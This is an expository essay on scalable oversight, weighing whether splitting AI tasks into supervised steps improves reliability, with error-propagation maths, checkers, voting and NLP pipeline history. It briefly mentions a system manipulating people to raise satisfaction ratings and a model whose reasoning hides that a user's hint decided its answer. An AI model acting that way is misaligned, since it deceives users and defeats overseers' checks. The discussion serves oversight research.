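# Whether Breaking a Task into Supervised Steps Makes AI Systems More or Less Reliable

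## What it means to supervise a task step by step, and why pipelines raise a doubt

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks people could not reliably judge unaided. Many of its proposals rely on decomposition, which means splitting a hard task into subtasks. An overseer (a person, or a model that people already trust) judges the work on each subtask, and a final step called recombination turns the subtask answers into an answer to the whole task. Engineers have built speech and translation systems out of separate stages for decades, and they have long complained that a mistake in an early stage causes mistakes in later ones. If supervised subtasks have the same problem, a method for making AI systems easier to supervise might also make them wrong more often.

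To judge a language model's short summary of a novel directly, a person must first read the novel. At 100,000 words, that takes most of a working day for a single judgement, and training a model takes thousands of judgements. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to split the task into steps that people can judge without reading the whole book. A simple program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), roughly 200 passages for an average book, and a model summarised each passage. The model then summarised those summaries in groups of ten to thirteen, joined end to end, and repeated the process to build a tree with one summary of the whole book at the top. For any summary in the tree, a paid labeller could read the few pages of text the model had worked from and choose the better of two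 candidates.

### The case for small steps

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, start from the requirement that training a system on a task takes some way to judge how well it did. A program can work out who won a game of Go, and a person can judge a system's work on photographs by looking at them. But no single person can take in enough of a country's economy, or of a large computer network under attack, to judge how well a system is managing it, and waiting years for the results gives feedback too slowly to learn from. Developers often use a measurable stand-in instead, such as user-reported satisfaction, but a system that optimises hard enough for it may learn to manipulate people into giving high ratings.

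Decomposition is a way to keep using people's own judgement. A small step is easier to judge than the whole task, so feedback on it deserves more trust. Wu and colleagues require a subtask to be simpler than its parent and its answer to help a person judge the parent. The subtask can still be hard. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect that some subtasks of safety research will stay hard enough for experts to disagree about them, but they still count decomposition as useful wherever each subtask is easier to judge correctly than the main task. They call it an open question how often that holds. Proponents also hope to widen the pool of overseers. According to *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a tree of local subtasks lets people who are not experts supervise a project without grasping its full scope. The steps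 also provide a record, so an overseer who finds an odd fact in a book summary can follow it down the tree to the passage it came from.

The same preference appears in training, where a model can get two kinds of feedback. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer, while process supervision gives it on each intermediate step. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists process supervision among the approaches to scalable oversight, alongside methods in which models argue against each other. Process supervision requires someone who can label a step right or wrong. This is often possible in mathematics, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that open-ended work by AI agents often lacks such labels.

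Factored cognition is the non-profit Ought's name for reasoning broken into many small, mostly independent tasks. Its project page, *Factored Cognition*, illustrates how far this might go with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question in a branch of physics you have never heard of, and you will probably fail. Now suppose you can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also gets 15 minutes, but works so fast that you get its answer immediately. If every copy has 100 copies of its own, there are 10,100 helpers, most of whom don't know the original question. Ought later ran experiments with people to see which problems can be solved this way.

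Iterated amplification turns the thought experiment into a training procedure. A person receives a question, puts a series of subquestions to copies of the current model, and uses the answers to write an answer to the original question. The model is then trained to predict that final answer from the question alone. As the model improves, the person and its copies can together answer slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The person doesn't have to look at everything the question is about. If asked for the largest risks in a hundred-page design document, they can look at small parts of it and ask subquestions that depend on even smaller parts. Christiano and colleagues say their key assumption is that a person coordinating several copies can do better than one copy working alone. The collaboration can be clumsy and expensive, as long as it helps at all.

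The finished model also does not keep the decomposition used in training. It is a direct mapping, or end-to-end system, which goes from input to final output with no required intermediate output, and it may solve the problem in a quite different way. Christiano and colleagues consider this a strength, because they concede that solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than considering it whole.

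### The doubt

In a staged pipeline, each stage receives the output of the stage before it. For example, an interpreting service might use one model to turn speech into text and a second to translate the text. If the first writes "ship" where the speaker said "sheep", the second may translate "ship" perfectly and still produce the wrong translation. Researchers call this a cascading error, meaning a wrong final answer caused by an earlier stage's mistake. One familiar worry is that the chance of a flawless run shrinks with every stage. A deeper objection, about information, applies even when each stage does its job well.

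Write T for the right answer, X for the original input, Y for what the first stage passes on and Z for what the second stage makes of it. If the second stage has only Y to go on, then

I(T;Z) ≤ I(T;Y) ≤ I(T;X),

where I(T;Z) measures how much Z reveals about T. This is the data processing inequality. *Is Classical Error Control Ready for IMT-2030?* (2026), a paper on radio receivers, applies it to a chain of signal-processing stages and draws the general moral: later stages can never recover the information that an earlier stage discarded. An ideal direct system therefore never has to lose to a pipeline. It has X, and if Y were useful it could work out Y for itself on the way. A pipeline has no such route back. Often the first thing to go missing is uncertainty, since a speech recogniser that was barely more confident of "ship" than of "sheep" still writes down one word, and the translator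 has no way of knowing it was a close call.

The book summaries show how this affects oversight. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model in Wu and colleagues' study had only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. Labellers judged each summary against its direct input, which higher up the tree consisted of other summaries rather than the book. A labeller at the next level who found a marriage proposal in both the input and the output would have been right, under those instructions, to approve the summary. Step checking, which means judging an intermediate step separately and rejecting or repairing it if it looks wrong, does not protect against a mistake already in the material the checker works from.

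Breaking a task into steps can lose information even when no step contains a mistake. Wu and colleagues describe a resentment that builds through a novel in details too slight for any chapter summary to mention, so every summary can be fair and the theme of the book still be lost. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) makes the general point that decomposition can cause failures of its own when subtasks are under-specified or lose their context. Combining the results can also go wrong. Ten correct findings that all rely on one unstated assumption are weaker evidence than ten independent ones, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way to account for such correlated errors.

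The inequality compares the information available to each system, not how much of it a real model trained on finite data will extract. Training a direct system well also requires good feedback on its final answers, and scalable oversight is for cases where nobody can give that feedback. The ideal direct system may therefore be one that nobody knows how to train. The argument also assumes that the later stage sees only Y. If that stage can look at X again, the bound on Z no longer applies. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) calls the relevant property re-derivability, meaning the extent to which a stage can rebuild what it needs from the original problem.

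### Four things that go by the name of intermediate step

Writers use "intermediate step" for at least four arrangements, and re-derivability differs a good deal between them.

In a pipeline proper, the stages are separate models. In the strict version, a later stage receives only the previous stage's message. It might detect that the message is garbled, but it cannot check a plausible message against the source. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a "re-grounded" version, which can look identical on a diagram but also gives each stage the original problem, and so some chance of overruling the previous stage.

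With **intermediate targets used in training**, a developer trains a single network to predict both the answer and something on the way to it, such as a steering angle and a map of pedestrians' positions. When the network runs, its later layers normally receive its whole internal state, and the map is only one readout of that state. The steering can therefore be right when the map is wrong, and an overseer who inspects the map may not be inspecting what the steering depends on. If the designer forces everything through the map, the system becomes a strict pipeline again. Iterated amplification is an extreme case because its steps exist only while the training data is being made. The model learns the error in a bad subanswer and may repeat it as a subanswer in the next round.

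In **chain of thought**, a language model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer, all within one context, the continuous text it works from. Each step can draw on the question and everything written so far, so the model can correct earlier mistakes, but those mistakes also stay in the text and may pull later steps towards them. An overseer cannot be sure of the reasoning's faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what determined the answer. For example, a user's hint about the answer they expect can determine the model's answer without being mentioned in the reasoning.

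*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan et al., 2023) describes **factored decomposition**, in which a model lists subquestions, some with gaps for the answers to others. The model answers each self-contained subquestion in a fresh context, without the original question. It then fills in the gaps, revises the list and repeats until it has what it needs. A final call answers the original question from the collected subanswers. While answering a subquestion, the model cannot correct an earlier answer, because it sees only what was copied into the subquestion. It has a chance to do so between rounds, when it can rewrite or drop subquestions, and in the final call, when it sees the original question again and might notice a conflict. The isolation is deliberate, so that a user's hint cannot sway a subanswer if the subquestion leaves it out.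 The paper also defines a halfway form, chain-of-thought decomposition, which keeps the subquestions and subanswers but writes them all in one context.

A later step can correct an earlier one because it has access to the original problem, but that access also lets a misleading hint reach every step at once and leaves the overseer less sure what any given step relied on. None of the four options seems to remove this tension.

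### Two meanings of reliability

A system can be reliable in the sense that its final answer is usually right, but an overseer also cares how often they will notice when it is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues draw this distinction for safety research. Researchers might fail to find a way to make the next model safe and know it, or they might fail while their evidence looks compelling, in which case people deploy an unsafe model with confidence.

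A less accurate system can let fewer errors go undetected, as in this invented example. Suppose a direct system gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and an overseer who sees only the answers catches 20 of the 100 wrong ones, so 80 errors get through. A staged system gets 850 right, but the overseer can inspect its steps and catches 120 of the 150 errors, so 30 get through. The staged system is better for someone who mainly fears undetected mistakes, but it leaves 120 rejected answers to redo, compared with 20 for the direct system. The choice between them depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a rejected answer.

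Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, make this more precise by measuring people's accuracy separately on the items a model got wrong and the items it got right. Overall accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by how often each case occurs, so it can rise even as accuracy on the model's errors, the part that matters for oversight, falls. If a model is right 90% of the time, an aid that makes people 5 points more accurate on its correct answers and 30 points less accurate on its errors raises their overall score by 1.5 points. Both measures are necessary, since an overseer who rejected everything would catch every error but also reject every correct answer.

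### What a fair comparison needs

Running a task in stages usually takes more computation. A pipeline that calls a model four times should therefore be compared with a direct system given the same amount. The direct system could use it to reason for longer, or to answer several times and take a vote. Staged systems can also take more computation to train. Christiano and colleagues put iterated amplification at about twice as much per question as ordinary training on known answers, because the system has to generate its own training targets.

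Equal data is harder to define, because it could mean equal numbers of judgements or equal hours of labour. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting judgements of book summaries without the tree would cost over 50 times as much per judgement, since somebody would have to read each book, so the two definitions lead to very different comparisons. Using equal numbers of judgements tests whether working in steps is a better way to solve the problem. Someone with a fixed budget for overseers would want the comparison based on equal hours.

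It also helps to change one thing at a time. Bu and colleagues, in *The Decomposition Tax*, object that an earlier comparison by Radhakrishnan and colleagues changed both the number of calls and the information each call received. Bu and colleagues' design holds fixed the model, the stages, the instructions and the limit on output length, and varies only whether later stages receive the original problem. Adding the problem also lengthens the input, so they include a placebo that adds most of the same length but has nearly all its words blanked out. This isolates the effect of withholding the problem, but it only compares one pipeline with another, so they also run the same model in a single call. Another tool, the oracle test, replaces one stage's output with the correct one and measures how much the final answers improve, which shows how much that stage's errors harmed the later stages.

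None of these controls adds an overseer to the experiment. Without one, a comparison can show how often each system's final answer is right, but not how many of the wrong answers an overseer would have caught.

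## Mathematical results on how errors build up, and on what stops them

Simple arithmetic can add an overseer to the comparison. Suppose a direct system answers 90% of questions correctly, while a pipeline for the same task has three stages, each right 95% of the time if its input is right. These invented figures make it easy to see how much a checker or a vote improves a pipeline, and how much of that improvement depends on assumptions.

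### When every step has to be right

Let each of n steps go wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and let the final answer be right only if every step is. The first step is right with probability 1 − e, the first two are both right with probability (1 − e)², and so on, which gives

P(final answer right) = (1 − e)ⁿ ≤ exp(−en).

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves both parts. The right-hand bound means accuracy falls at least exponentially with the number of steps. Three stages that are each 95% accurate give an overall accuracy of 85.7%, so the pipeline is less accurate than the direct system even though each stage is more accurate. Ten such stages give 59.9%. To match the direct system, each stage would need an error rate of about 3.5% in a three-stage pipeline and about 1.05% in a ten-stage one.

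Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that the reliability of a language model's long output depends on a few decision points. People often apply the formula to every token instead, and conclude that long outputs are almost bound to fail. At an error rate of 0.1% per token, a 2,000-token answer would be flawless only 13.5% of the time. If only 20 of those tokens matter, the same error rate gives a 98% chance that all 20 are correct. The researchers predict that reliability falls more slowly than exponentially as outputs get longer, and stops falling once the number of decision points stops growing. For a pipeline, too, n should count only the places where a mistake would change the final answer.

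The 85.7% figure, which assumes that the stages make errors independently, is close to the worst case. If the three stages never went wrong on the same question, 15% of runs would fail and accuracy would be 85%. If they always went wrong on the same questions, accuracy would be 95%. Errors that coincide across stages therefore help a pipeline, because three errors on the same question cause only one failed run instead of three.

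The assumption that later stages never repair a mistake matters much more. Suppose a stage that receives a wrong result has probability q of correcting it, perhaps because it can consult the original problem. In a long pipeline, the share of runs on track settles at q/(q + e), where as many runs go wrong at each stage as recover. With q at one half and e at 5%, accuracy never drops below 90.9%, however many stages there are. With q at zero, it falls towards zero as stages are added, which is why re-derivability matters so much in a long pipeline.

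### Adding a checker

Now add an overseer who checks each step before it goes any further, catches 80% of the wrong ones, accepts all the correct ones, and orders a fresh attempt after each rejection. Out of 100 attempts at a step, 95 are right and get through. The overseer rejects four of the five wrong ones and misses the other. That leaves 96 accepted attempts with one error among them, an error rate of 1.04%. In general, for a catch rate c,

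error rate per accepted step = e(1 − c) / (1 − ec).

Three stages now reach 96.9%, well above the direct system, and ten reach about 90%, level with it. The pipeline needs only about 4% more attempts than before, although someone has to check each one. Wrongly rejecting good work is fairly harmless. If the overseer also rejected 10% of correct steps, the error rate per step would rise only to 1.16%, and the main effect would be to raise the extra attempts from about 4% to about 16%.

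The calculation's result depends on treating each retry as a fresh draw with the same 95% chance of success. If the 5% of failures instead come from questions on which the stage always makes the same mistake, each retry gives the overseer another chance to miss it, and retrying until something passes brings the error rate back to 5%. It would be better to stop at the first rejection and hand the step to someone else, because four out of five errors would then be known failures and only one would go unnoticed.

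The system in *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) comes close to this check-and-retry model. While a language model writes out a piece of symbolic mathematics, a computer algebra program tests each expression within milliseconds. If a check fails, the system tells the model what the mistake is, and the model continues from the same spot. The checker is ordinary code, so there is no particular reason to expect it to miss the same mistakes as the model, and a retry that starts with information about the mistake should do better than a fresh attempt. The method only works for steps that code can check. Also, the first step a checker rejects may only be where an earlier mistake became visible, in which case retrying that step leaves the cause in place (*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, 2026).

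The comparison so far has been unfair because the direct system had no overseer. With an overseer who catches 80% of its wrong answers and orders retries on the same terms, it reaches 97.8%, better than the three-stage pipeline. The pipeline only does better if steps are easier to judge than whole answers. With three stages, the two systems are equally reliable when the direct system's overseer catches about 71% of wrong final answers. An overseer who catches only 20% of them, as in the earlier example of an overseer who sees nothing but answers, raises the direct system to 91.8%, which is clearly worse than three checked stages but still slightly better than ten. I would therefore be wary of any argument for decomposition that includes the error rate of the steps but not how much harder the whole is to check.

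### When stages pass on numbers

"Right or wrong" is too coarse a description for a stage that passes on a distance or a temperature, where the size of the error matters. Write eₖ for the gap between what stage k produces and what it would produce in an error-free pipeline. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, describe each stage by two numbers: εₖ, the most error it adds by itself, and Lₖ, the largest factor by which it can magnify a difference in its input (its Lipschitz constant). Then

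eₖ ≤ εₖ + Lₖ eₖ₋₁, with e₀ = 0.

For three stages this gives e₃ ≤ ε₃ + L₃ε₂ + L₃L₂ε₁. Each stage's own error passes through the magnification of every stage after it, and for n stages the pattern becomes

e_n ≤ Σ ε_k ∏_{j>k} L_j, summing over stages k = 1 to n.

Suppose each stage of a pipeline adds at most 1 cm of error. If every stage halves the error it receives, the total is at most 1.75 cm after three stages and never exceeds 2 cm for any number of stages. If every stage doubles the error it receives, the bound is 7 cm after three stages and over 10 metres after ten. With doubling, an engineer should look first at the first stage, which accounts for 4 cm of the 7 cm bound, but with halving the last stage contributes most and should be checked first.

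A stage that averages ten readings reduces an error in any one of them to a tenth of its size. A stage that projects a direction into the distance magnifies errors, so a direction that is one degree off misses by 17 cm at 10 metres and by 17 metres at a kilometre. An exact stage, such as a calculator, adds no error of its own but can still magnify errors in its input.

The bound is a worst case, and errors in opposite directions may cancel. It can also be too optimistic, because it assumes εₖ holds for every input. A trained model often does worse on inputs unlike its training data, and an upstream mistake can easily produce such inputs, so the error a stage adds may grow with the error it inherits. The formula also fits decisions poorly. If a stage outputs "brake" below 50 metres and "carry on" above it, most errors don't change its output, but near 50 metres an error of a few centimetres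 can reverse it, and no finite L describes that jump.

### Voting and restoring stages

John von Neumann showed in 1956 that a reliable computer can consist of unreliable parts, provided that it has spare copies of them and that majority votes keep correcting the copies along the way. Suppose three copies of a stage each err 5% of the time, independently, and the majority answer goes forward. The vote is wrong only if at least two copies are, which happens with probability

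3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 0.7%.

Two more voters cut the error by a further factor of about six, and so do the next two. Adding two voters to each step therefore lets a pipeline grow about six times longer with the same overall accuracy. Researchers have used this kind of voting to get language models through a million-step puzzle.

Copies of one model are unlikely to err independently, though. Suppose that each copy still has a total error rate of 5%, but all three make the same mistake on 3% of questions and err independently on the rest. The vote's error rate is then 3.1% instead of 0.7%, and adding more copies cannot bring it below 3%. The table shows the effect on the whole pipeline, for comparison with the direct system's 90%.

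| How each step runs | Error per step | Three stages right | Ten stages right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no check | 5% | 85.7% | 59.9% |
| Checker catches 80%, independent retries | 1.04% | 96.9% | 90.1% |
| Vote of three, independent errors | 0.7% | 97.8% | 93.0% |
| Vote of three, mostly shared errors | 3.1% | 90.9% | 72.8% |

Ferreira (2026), in *Cognitive Cells*, applies a standard formula from survey statistics to the same problem. If the correctness of any two voters has correlation ρ, then N voters are equivalent to about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, ten voters are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones and a hundred to 4.8, and adding more never raises the number past five. The formula counts answers only as right or wrong, so it underestimates how well voting works on open-ended questions. For example, if two of five copies give the same correct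 answer and the other three each give a different wrong one, the correct answer wins with only two votes.

Voting on each step leaves in place any mistake that wins the vote, whereas von Neumann's restoring stages can also undo damage from earlier steps. In Ferreira's version for language models, several verifiers examine the partial result every few steps and a majority corrects it. According to Ferreira, accuracy then stays above a fixed level however long the pipeline is, if the restoring stage errs less often than the stretch of work it corrects. I think the verifiers also need some way to recover the right value, which the spare copies provide in von Neumann's design. A verifier given only a plausible but wrong intermediate result has no source for the right value.

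Three stages with three voters each take nine model calls and reach 97.8% accuracy, while a majority vote over nine independent answers from the direct system would be right 99.9% of the time. A direct call may well take more computation than a call to one stage, and the 99.9% assumes that nine attempts at the same hard question fail independently, which is hard to believe. But the 97.8% also assumes independence, so the staged system has no automatic advantage.

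### What a discarded detail costs

Voting and checking cannot lift the limit that the data processing inequality puts on a strict pipeline. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) restates that limit in terms of wrong decisions. If φ(X) is what a first stage extracts from an input X, then

lowest achievable error using X ≤ lowest achievable error using φ(X).

because a system with X can always compute φ(X) for itself.

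Whether a summary loses anything important depends on what the later stages need it for. For example, a system might have to determine whether two switches are in the same position, when each is set independently and is equally likely to be up or down. If the first stage reports only the left switch, the second stage will be right only half the time, even if every report is accurate and an overseer who checks the reports finds nothing wrong. If the task concerned only the left switch, the same report would contain everything the second stage needs.

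When data are limited, though, discarding part of the input can help. Suppose an input consists of 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no features, one of which always equals the right answer, and a learner has to find that feature from ten examples. Each irrelevant feature has a 1/1,024 chance of matching the answer in all ten, so on average about one of them looks as good as the correct feature. A first stage that deletes the 999 irrelevant features adds no information, but it makes the learner more accurate. With thirty examples, the chance that any irrelevant feature matches every time is about one in a million, so deleting them has almost no benefit.

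Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove a general result of this kind. They study problems with two possible answers and a classifier that approaches the best possible classifier as its training set grows. They show that, for any finite number of training examples, some way of processing the input first will improve the classifier's accuracy. The theorem guarantees that such a stage exists, but not that the stage an engineer chooses will help. In the example above, someone had to know which feature to keep, and deleting the wrong one would have left the learner guessing.

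### Learning from intermediate answers

Intermediate steps can do more than reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose half the bits in a row of d bits matter, and a learner that isn't told which ones must work out whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. Gradual improvement is very poorly suited to this problem, because a guess that includes all but one of the right bits does no better than a coin toss, so the learner can't tell that it is getting close.

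In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) add intermediate answers to the training data. These give the odd-or-even result for each pair of relevant bits, then for each pair of pairs, and so on up to the whole set, so each answer depends on just two earlier ones. Wies et al. prove that a simple recurrent network trained this way can reach any desired accuracy with a number of updates that grows only polynomially with d. Without the intermediate answers, ordinary full gradient descent needs exponentially many updates to do noticeably better than chance.

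A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, learned nothing on 32 bits in over two million training steps from final answers alone, but learned the task easily with intermediate answers.

The odd-or-even task is hard for gradient descent, but ordinary linear algebra can find the relevant bits from error-free examples. Wies and colleagues' main theorem covers every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, because any such computation breaks down into polynomially many simple operations, each using a small fixed number of earlier results. When trained on the correct result of every operation, their network can learn any of these functions efficiently. Under standard assumptions from cryptography or complexity theory, some of these functions cannot be learned by any polynomial-time learner that sees only final answers.

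Mistakes still build up when the trained network runs, because it relies on its own intermediate answers instead of the correct ones it was given in training. Wies and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates, each measured with correct inputs. This holds even if the errors are not independent. Ten steps with error rates of 1% or less therefore give the right final answer at least 90% of the time, much as in the worked example. Intermediate supervision helps because it can make such low error rates attainable.

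For oversight, the theorem's most demanding assumption is that every operation has a correct label. Whoever writes the intermediate answers for the odd-or-even task must already know which bits matter, and so must have solved the hard part. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a few labels would bring a similar benefit. They also say it remains unclear which tasks need decomposition and which a direct system could learn anyway.

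### How many examples a chain of thought saves

Related theoretical work concerns how many training examples a learner needs. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) considers an unknown rule that takes a text and adds one token. The rule is applied T times, and the last token is the answer. The learner sees either the full chains or only their last tokens, and in both cases is tested on predicting the last token for a new input. The paper measures how flexible the set of candidate rules is by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which those rules can produce every possible pattern of yes and no.

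If the VC dimension is finite, the number of examples needed to learn from final answers alone grows at most in proportion to T, and for some sets of rules it grows that fast. Joshi and colleagues showed that with full chains the number grows no faster than the logarithm of T. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, have since proved that with full chains it need not grow with T at all. They also found that for essentially any standard growth rate from constant to linear, there is a set of rules with that rate when learning from final answers alone. A long chain therefore does not by itself make final answers a poor source of training data.

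Learning from final answers can take more computing time than learning from each step, even when both need a similar number of examples. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) notes that when a system repeatedly applies a linear classifier to its own output, learning the classifier from final answers is computationally hard under standard assumptions, but learning to predict each next token is easy.

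These example counts assume that the true rule is among the candidates and that the chains contain no mistakes. The advantage of full chains also depends on using the same rule at every step. Joshi and colleagues explain that if each step has its own rule, the number of examples has to grow with T even when the learner sees the full chains. The results therefore apply much better to one language model writing a chain of thought than to a pipeline of different models.

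### Proving that failures are rare

Reliability also has to be demonstrated, which can be much easier for a system built from separate parts. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016), written at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, discusses self-driving cars. To tell whether a system fails at rate ε or twice that often, a tester has to see some failures, which takes on the order of 1/ε examples. If the requirement is one failure in a billion, testing a direct system takes about a billion examples.

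A modular system can contain parts that cause harm only if they all fail together. A crash might require that the camera misses a car, that the radar misses it too, and that the car is in a dangerous position. Let z₁, …, z_T be T such events, and suppose the earlier ones raise the probability of each by at most a factor c. Then

P(all T happen) ≤ cᵀ × P(z₁) × … × P(z_T).

With three events of probability one in a million each and c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By the paper's formula, roughly 16 million examples with none of the three events would establish this bound with 95% confidence. No one could confirm a rate this low by testing the whole system.

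This is the reverse of the pipeline arithmetic, in which a single failure spoiled the answer. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate the whole car's failure probability by adding up the failure probabilities of its modules, doubling the sum, and adding the chance that the car fails even though every module worked. They expect that last term to be close to zero and give a sudden tyre explosion as an example. In a decomposed research task, mistakes in recombining the parts would fall under the same term, and there is much less reason to expect them to be rare.

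The result depends mostly on the factor c, which is assumed in advance. If two sensors each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million cases. If one in ten of each sensor's failures coincides with a failure of the other, the rate is once in 10,000. The only direct way to measure this rate is to observe joint failures, which takes about as many examples as the decomposition was supposed to save. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua support their assumption in one case by arguing that cars in dangerous positions are close and so easier to detect. An overseer who multiplies the failure rates of several AI checkers would need at least as good a reason to treat their failures as independent.

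### Feedback on steps or only on outcomes

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, outcome supervision needs only modestly more data than process supervision, even though a score for every step contains more information than a score for the whole. Similarly, you can work out the price of each dish from restaurant bills that show only totals, if the dishes appear in enough different combinations.

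Their setting is reinforcement learning from a fixed set of recorded attempts, each H steps long. The score of an attempt is the sum of the scores of its steps, and the true scoring rule belongs to a known set R of candidates. From D attempts with totals only, their method estimates step scores and uses them to predict how well any new strategy would do. Up to a constant, its error is at most

H^(3/2) × √( C × log(|R|/δ) / D )

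with probability at least 1 − δ. The coverage coefficient C is the largest factor by which the new strategy favours any action in any situation, compared with the recorded attempts. Outcome supervision is then no harder than process supervision, up to factors polynomial in H. These factors are not trivial. The bound requires D to grow with the cube of H, so twice as many steps could mean eight times as many attempts.

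The coverage measure C can be very large for language models. Suppose an attempt consists of 20 choices between two options, and the recorded attempts chose at random. If the situation at each step does not depend on earlier choices, a new strategy that always picks a particular option uses it twice as often as the records do, so C is 2. But when a language model generates text, the situation at each step is the entire text so far. Each sequence of choices therefore leads to a different situation, and C for a strategy that always produces one particular sequence is 2²⁰, or about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that at the token level their measure reduces to coverage of whole attempts, which makes the guarantee very weak for long texts.

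*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that chooses its own attempts. With good coverage, outcome feedback again does almost as well as step feedback. But the paper also constructs a problem with only two steps and d unknown parameters in which step feedback needs about d²/ε² attempts to come within ε of the best strategy, while outcome feedback needs exponentially many in d even for a rough solution. Outcome feedback can therefore be inadequate even when a task has few steps.

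Jia and colleagues also show how to derive step feedback from outcomes. A program can run many completions from a partial solution and measure how often they succeed. The score for a step is how much it raises the expected result above the average for that point. A system that maximises these scores ends up with the same best strategy as one trained on the true outcomes. Using the expected result itself as the score, without subtracting the average, can lead to a worse strategy.

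Both papers assume that outcome scores are right on average. This is reasonable for mathematics problems with known answers, but not where people systematically overrate persuasive mistakes, a bias that more data would not fix. The theorems are good evidence against the claim that efficient learning always needs step feedback, but they don't address the original reason for wanting it, which was that people can judge steps more accurately than outcomes. Experiments are needed to show how process supervision performs in actual training.

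### Quantities that only measurement can supply

In the worked example, a ten-point change in the overseer's catch rate determines which system is more reliable. With ten stages, the pipeline matches the direct system when the overseer catches 80% of wrong steps. It reaches only 85.5% if the overseer catches 70%, and 94.9% if the overseer catches 90%. No theorem gives the catch rate of a tired expert reading the seventh step of an argument, or how often a model repeats its mistake when it tries again.

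The models also assume that a task comes with predefined steps, each right or wrong by itself. That is true of a calculation, but two people may divide a safety case or a plan for an experiment differently, and a step that is defensible alone can still be wrong given an assumption made in another step. Even the direct system's 90% has to be measured against known answers, which are not available for the tasks that scalable oversight is meant for.

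## Language and speech pipelines compared with end-to-end systems

Programs that analysed or translated language used to consist almost entirely of separate stages. Researchers later built end-to-end systems for many of the same tasks and have often scored both kinds on the same test sets, providing about two decades of comparisons.

### A parser that feeds a role labeller

*Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors* (Finkel, Manning and Ng, 2006) gave the classic description of how errors in one stage of a pipeline cause errors in later stages. Its main example was semantic role labelling, the task of working out who did what to whom in a sentence. In "The luxury auto maker last year sold 1,214 cars", the auto maker is the agent of "sold", the cars are what it sold, and "last year" gives the time. Role labellers of that period relied on a parser, a program that groups the words of a sentence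 into a tree of phrases. The labeller then decided which role, if any, each phrase filled. If the tree had no phrase consisting of "1,214 cars", the labeller had nothing to attach the role to and would almost certainly get it wrong.

Finkel and colleagues quote a 2005 oracle test by Kristina Toutanova that shows how much parsing errors lowered accuracy. Toutanova's role labeller had an F-score of 91.2 with correct parses and 80.0 with parses from a program. The F-score combines the share of the system's labels that are right with the share of the true labels that it finds. The parser's mistakes accounted for 11.2 of the 20 points between the working system and a perfect one.

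Most pipelines passed on only the most probable output of each stage, which can cause errors even when the probabilities are sensible. Suppose a parser gives one tree a probability of 40% and two others 30% each, and both of the less likely trees lead to the correct role. A pipeline that keeps only the top tree gets the role wrong, although the parser gave a combined probability of 60% to the trees that lead to the correct role.

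Finkel and colleagues sampled a tree according to the parser's probabilities, labeled the roles, and repeated the whole run many times. They then kept the most frequent final output. Because the method chooses an output only at the end, it preserves the parser's uncertainty until then. It usually needs only small changes to existing code.

With 50 draws per sentence, the F-score rose from 76.6 to 77.3 on newspaper text similar to the parser's training data. On sentences from the Brown corpus, which were less similar to that data, it rose from 63.4 to 64.6. The gain was probably larger there because the parser's initial output was less accurate. The researchers also tried a three-stage system for deciding whether one passage implies another. Its accuracy rose from 59.1% to 60.9%, on a test where guessing would score 50%.

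These gains mattered because the four best systems on the Brown sentences had finished within a point of each other. They are still small compared with the 11 points in the oracle test, even allowing for the different parser. Sampling can recover a correct tree that the parser ranked third, but not one to which it gave almost no probability. A ranked list of 50 parses did about as well as 50 random samples. Finkel and colleagues expected such lists to do worse in longer pipelines, where each stage keeps only its top few candidates and the variety from early stages disappears. They also wanted later stages to affect earlier ones, so that a low score from the role labeller would make a parse less probable.

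### Dropping the parse

By 2017 the best role labellers used no parser. Zhou and Xu (2015) and Marcheggiani and colleagues (2017) had already built parser-free systems good enough to cast doubt on the belief that the task needs a parse. In *Deep Semantic Role Labeling*, He, Lee and colleagues (2017) trained an eight-layer neural network that takes a sentence with its verb marked and tags each word with its role. A combination of five of these networks scored 84.6 on the newspaper test and 73.6 on the Brown sentences, compared with 80.3 and 68.8 for a 2008 combined system by Toutanova and colleagues that used parses.

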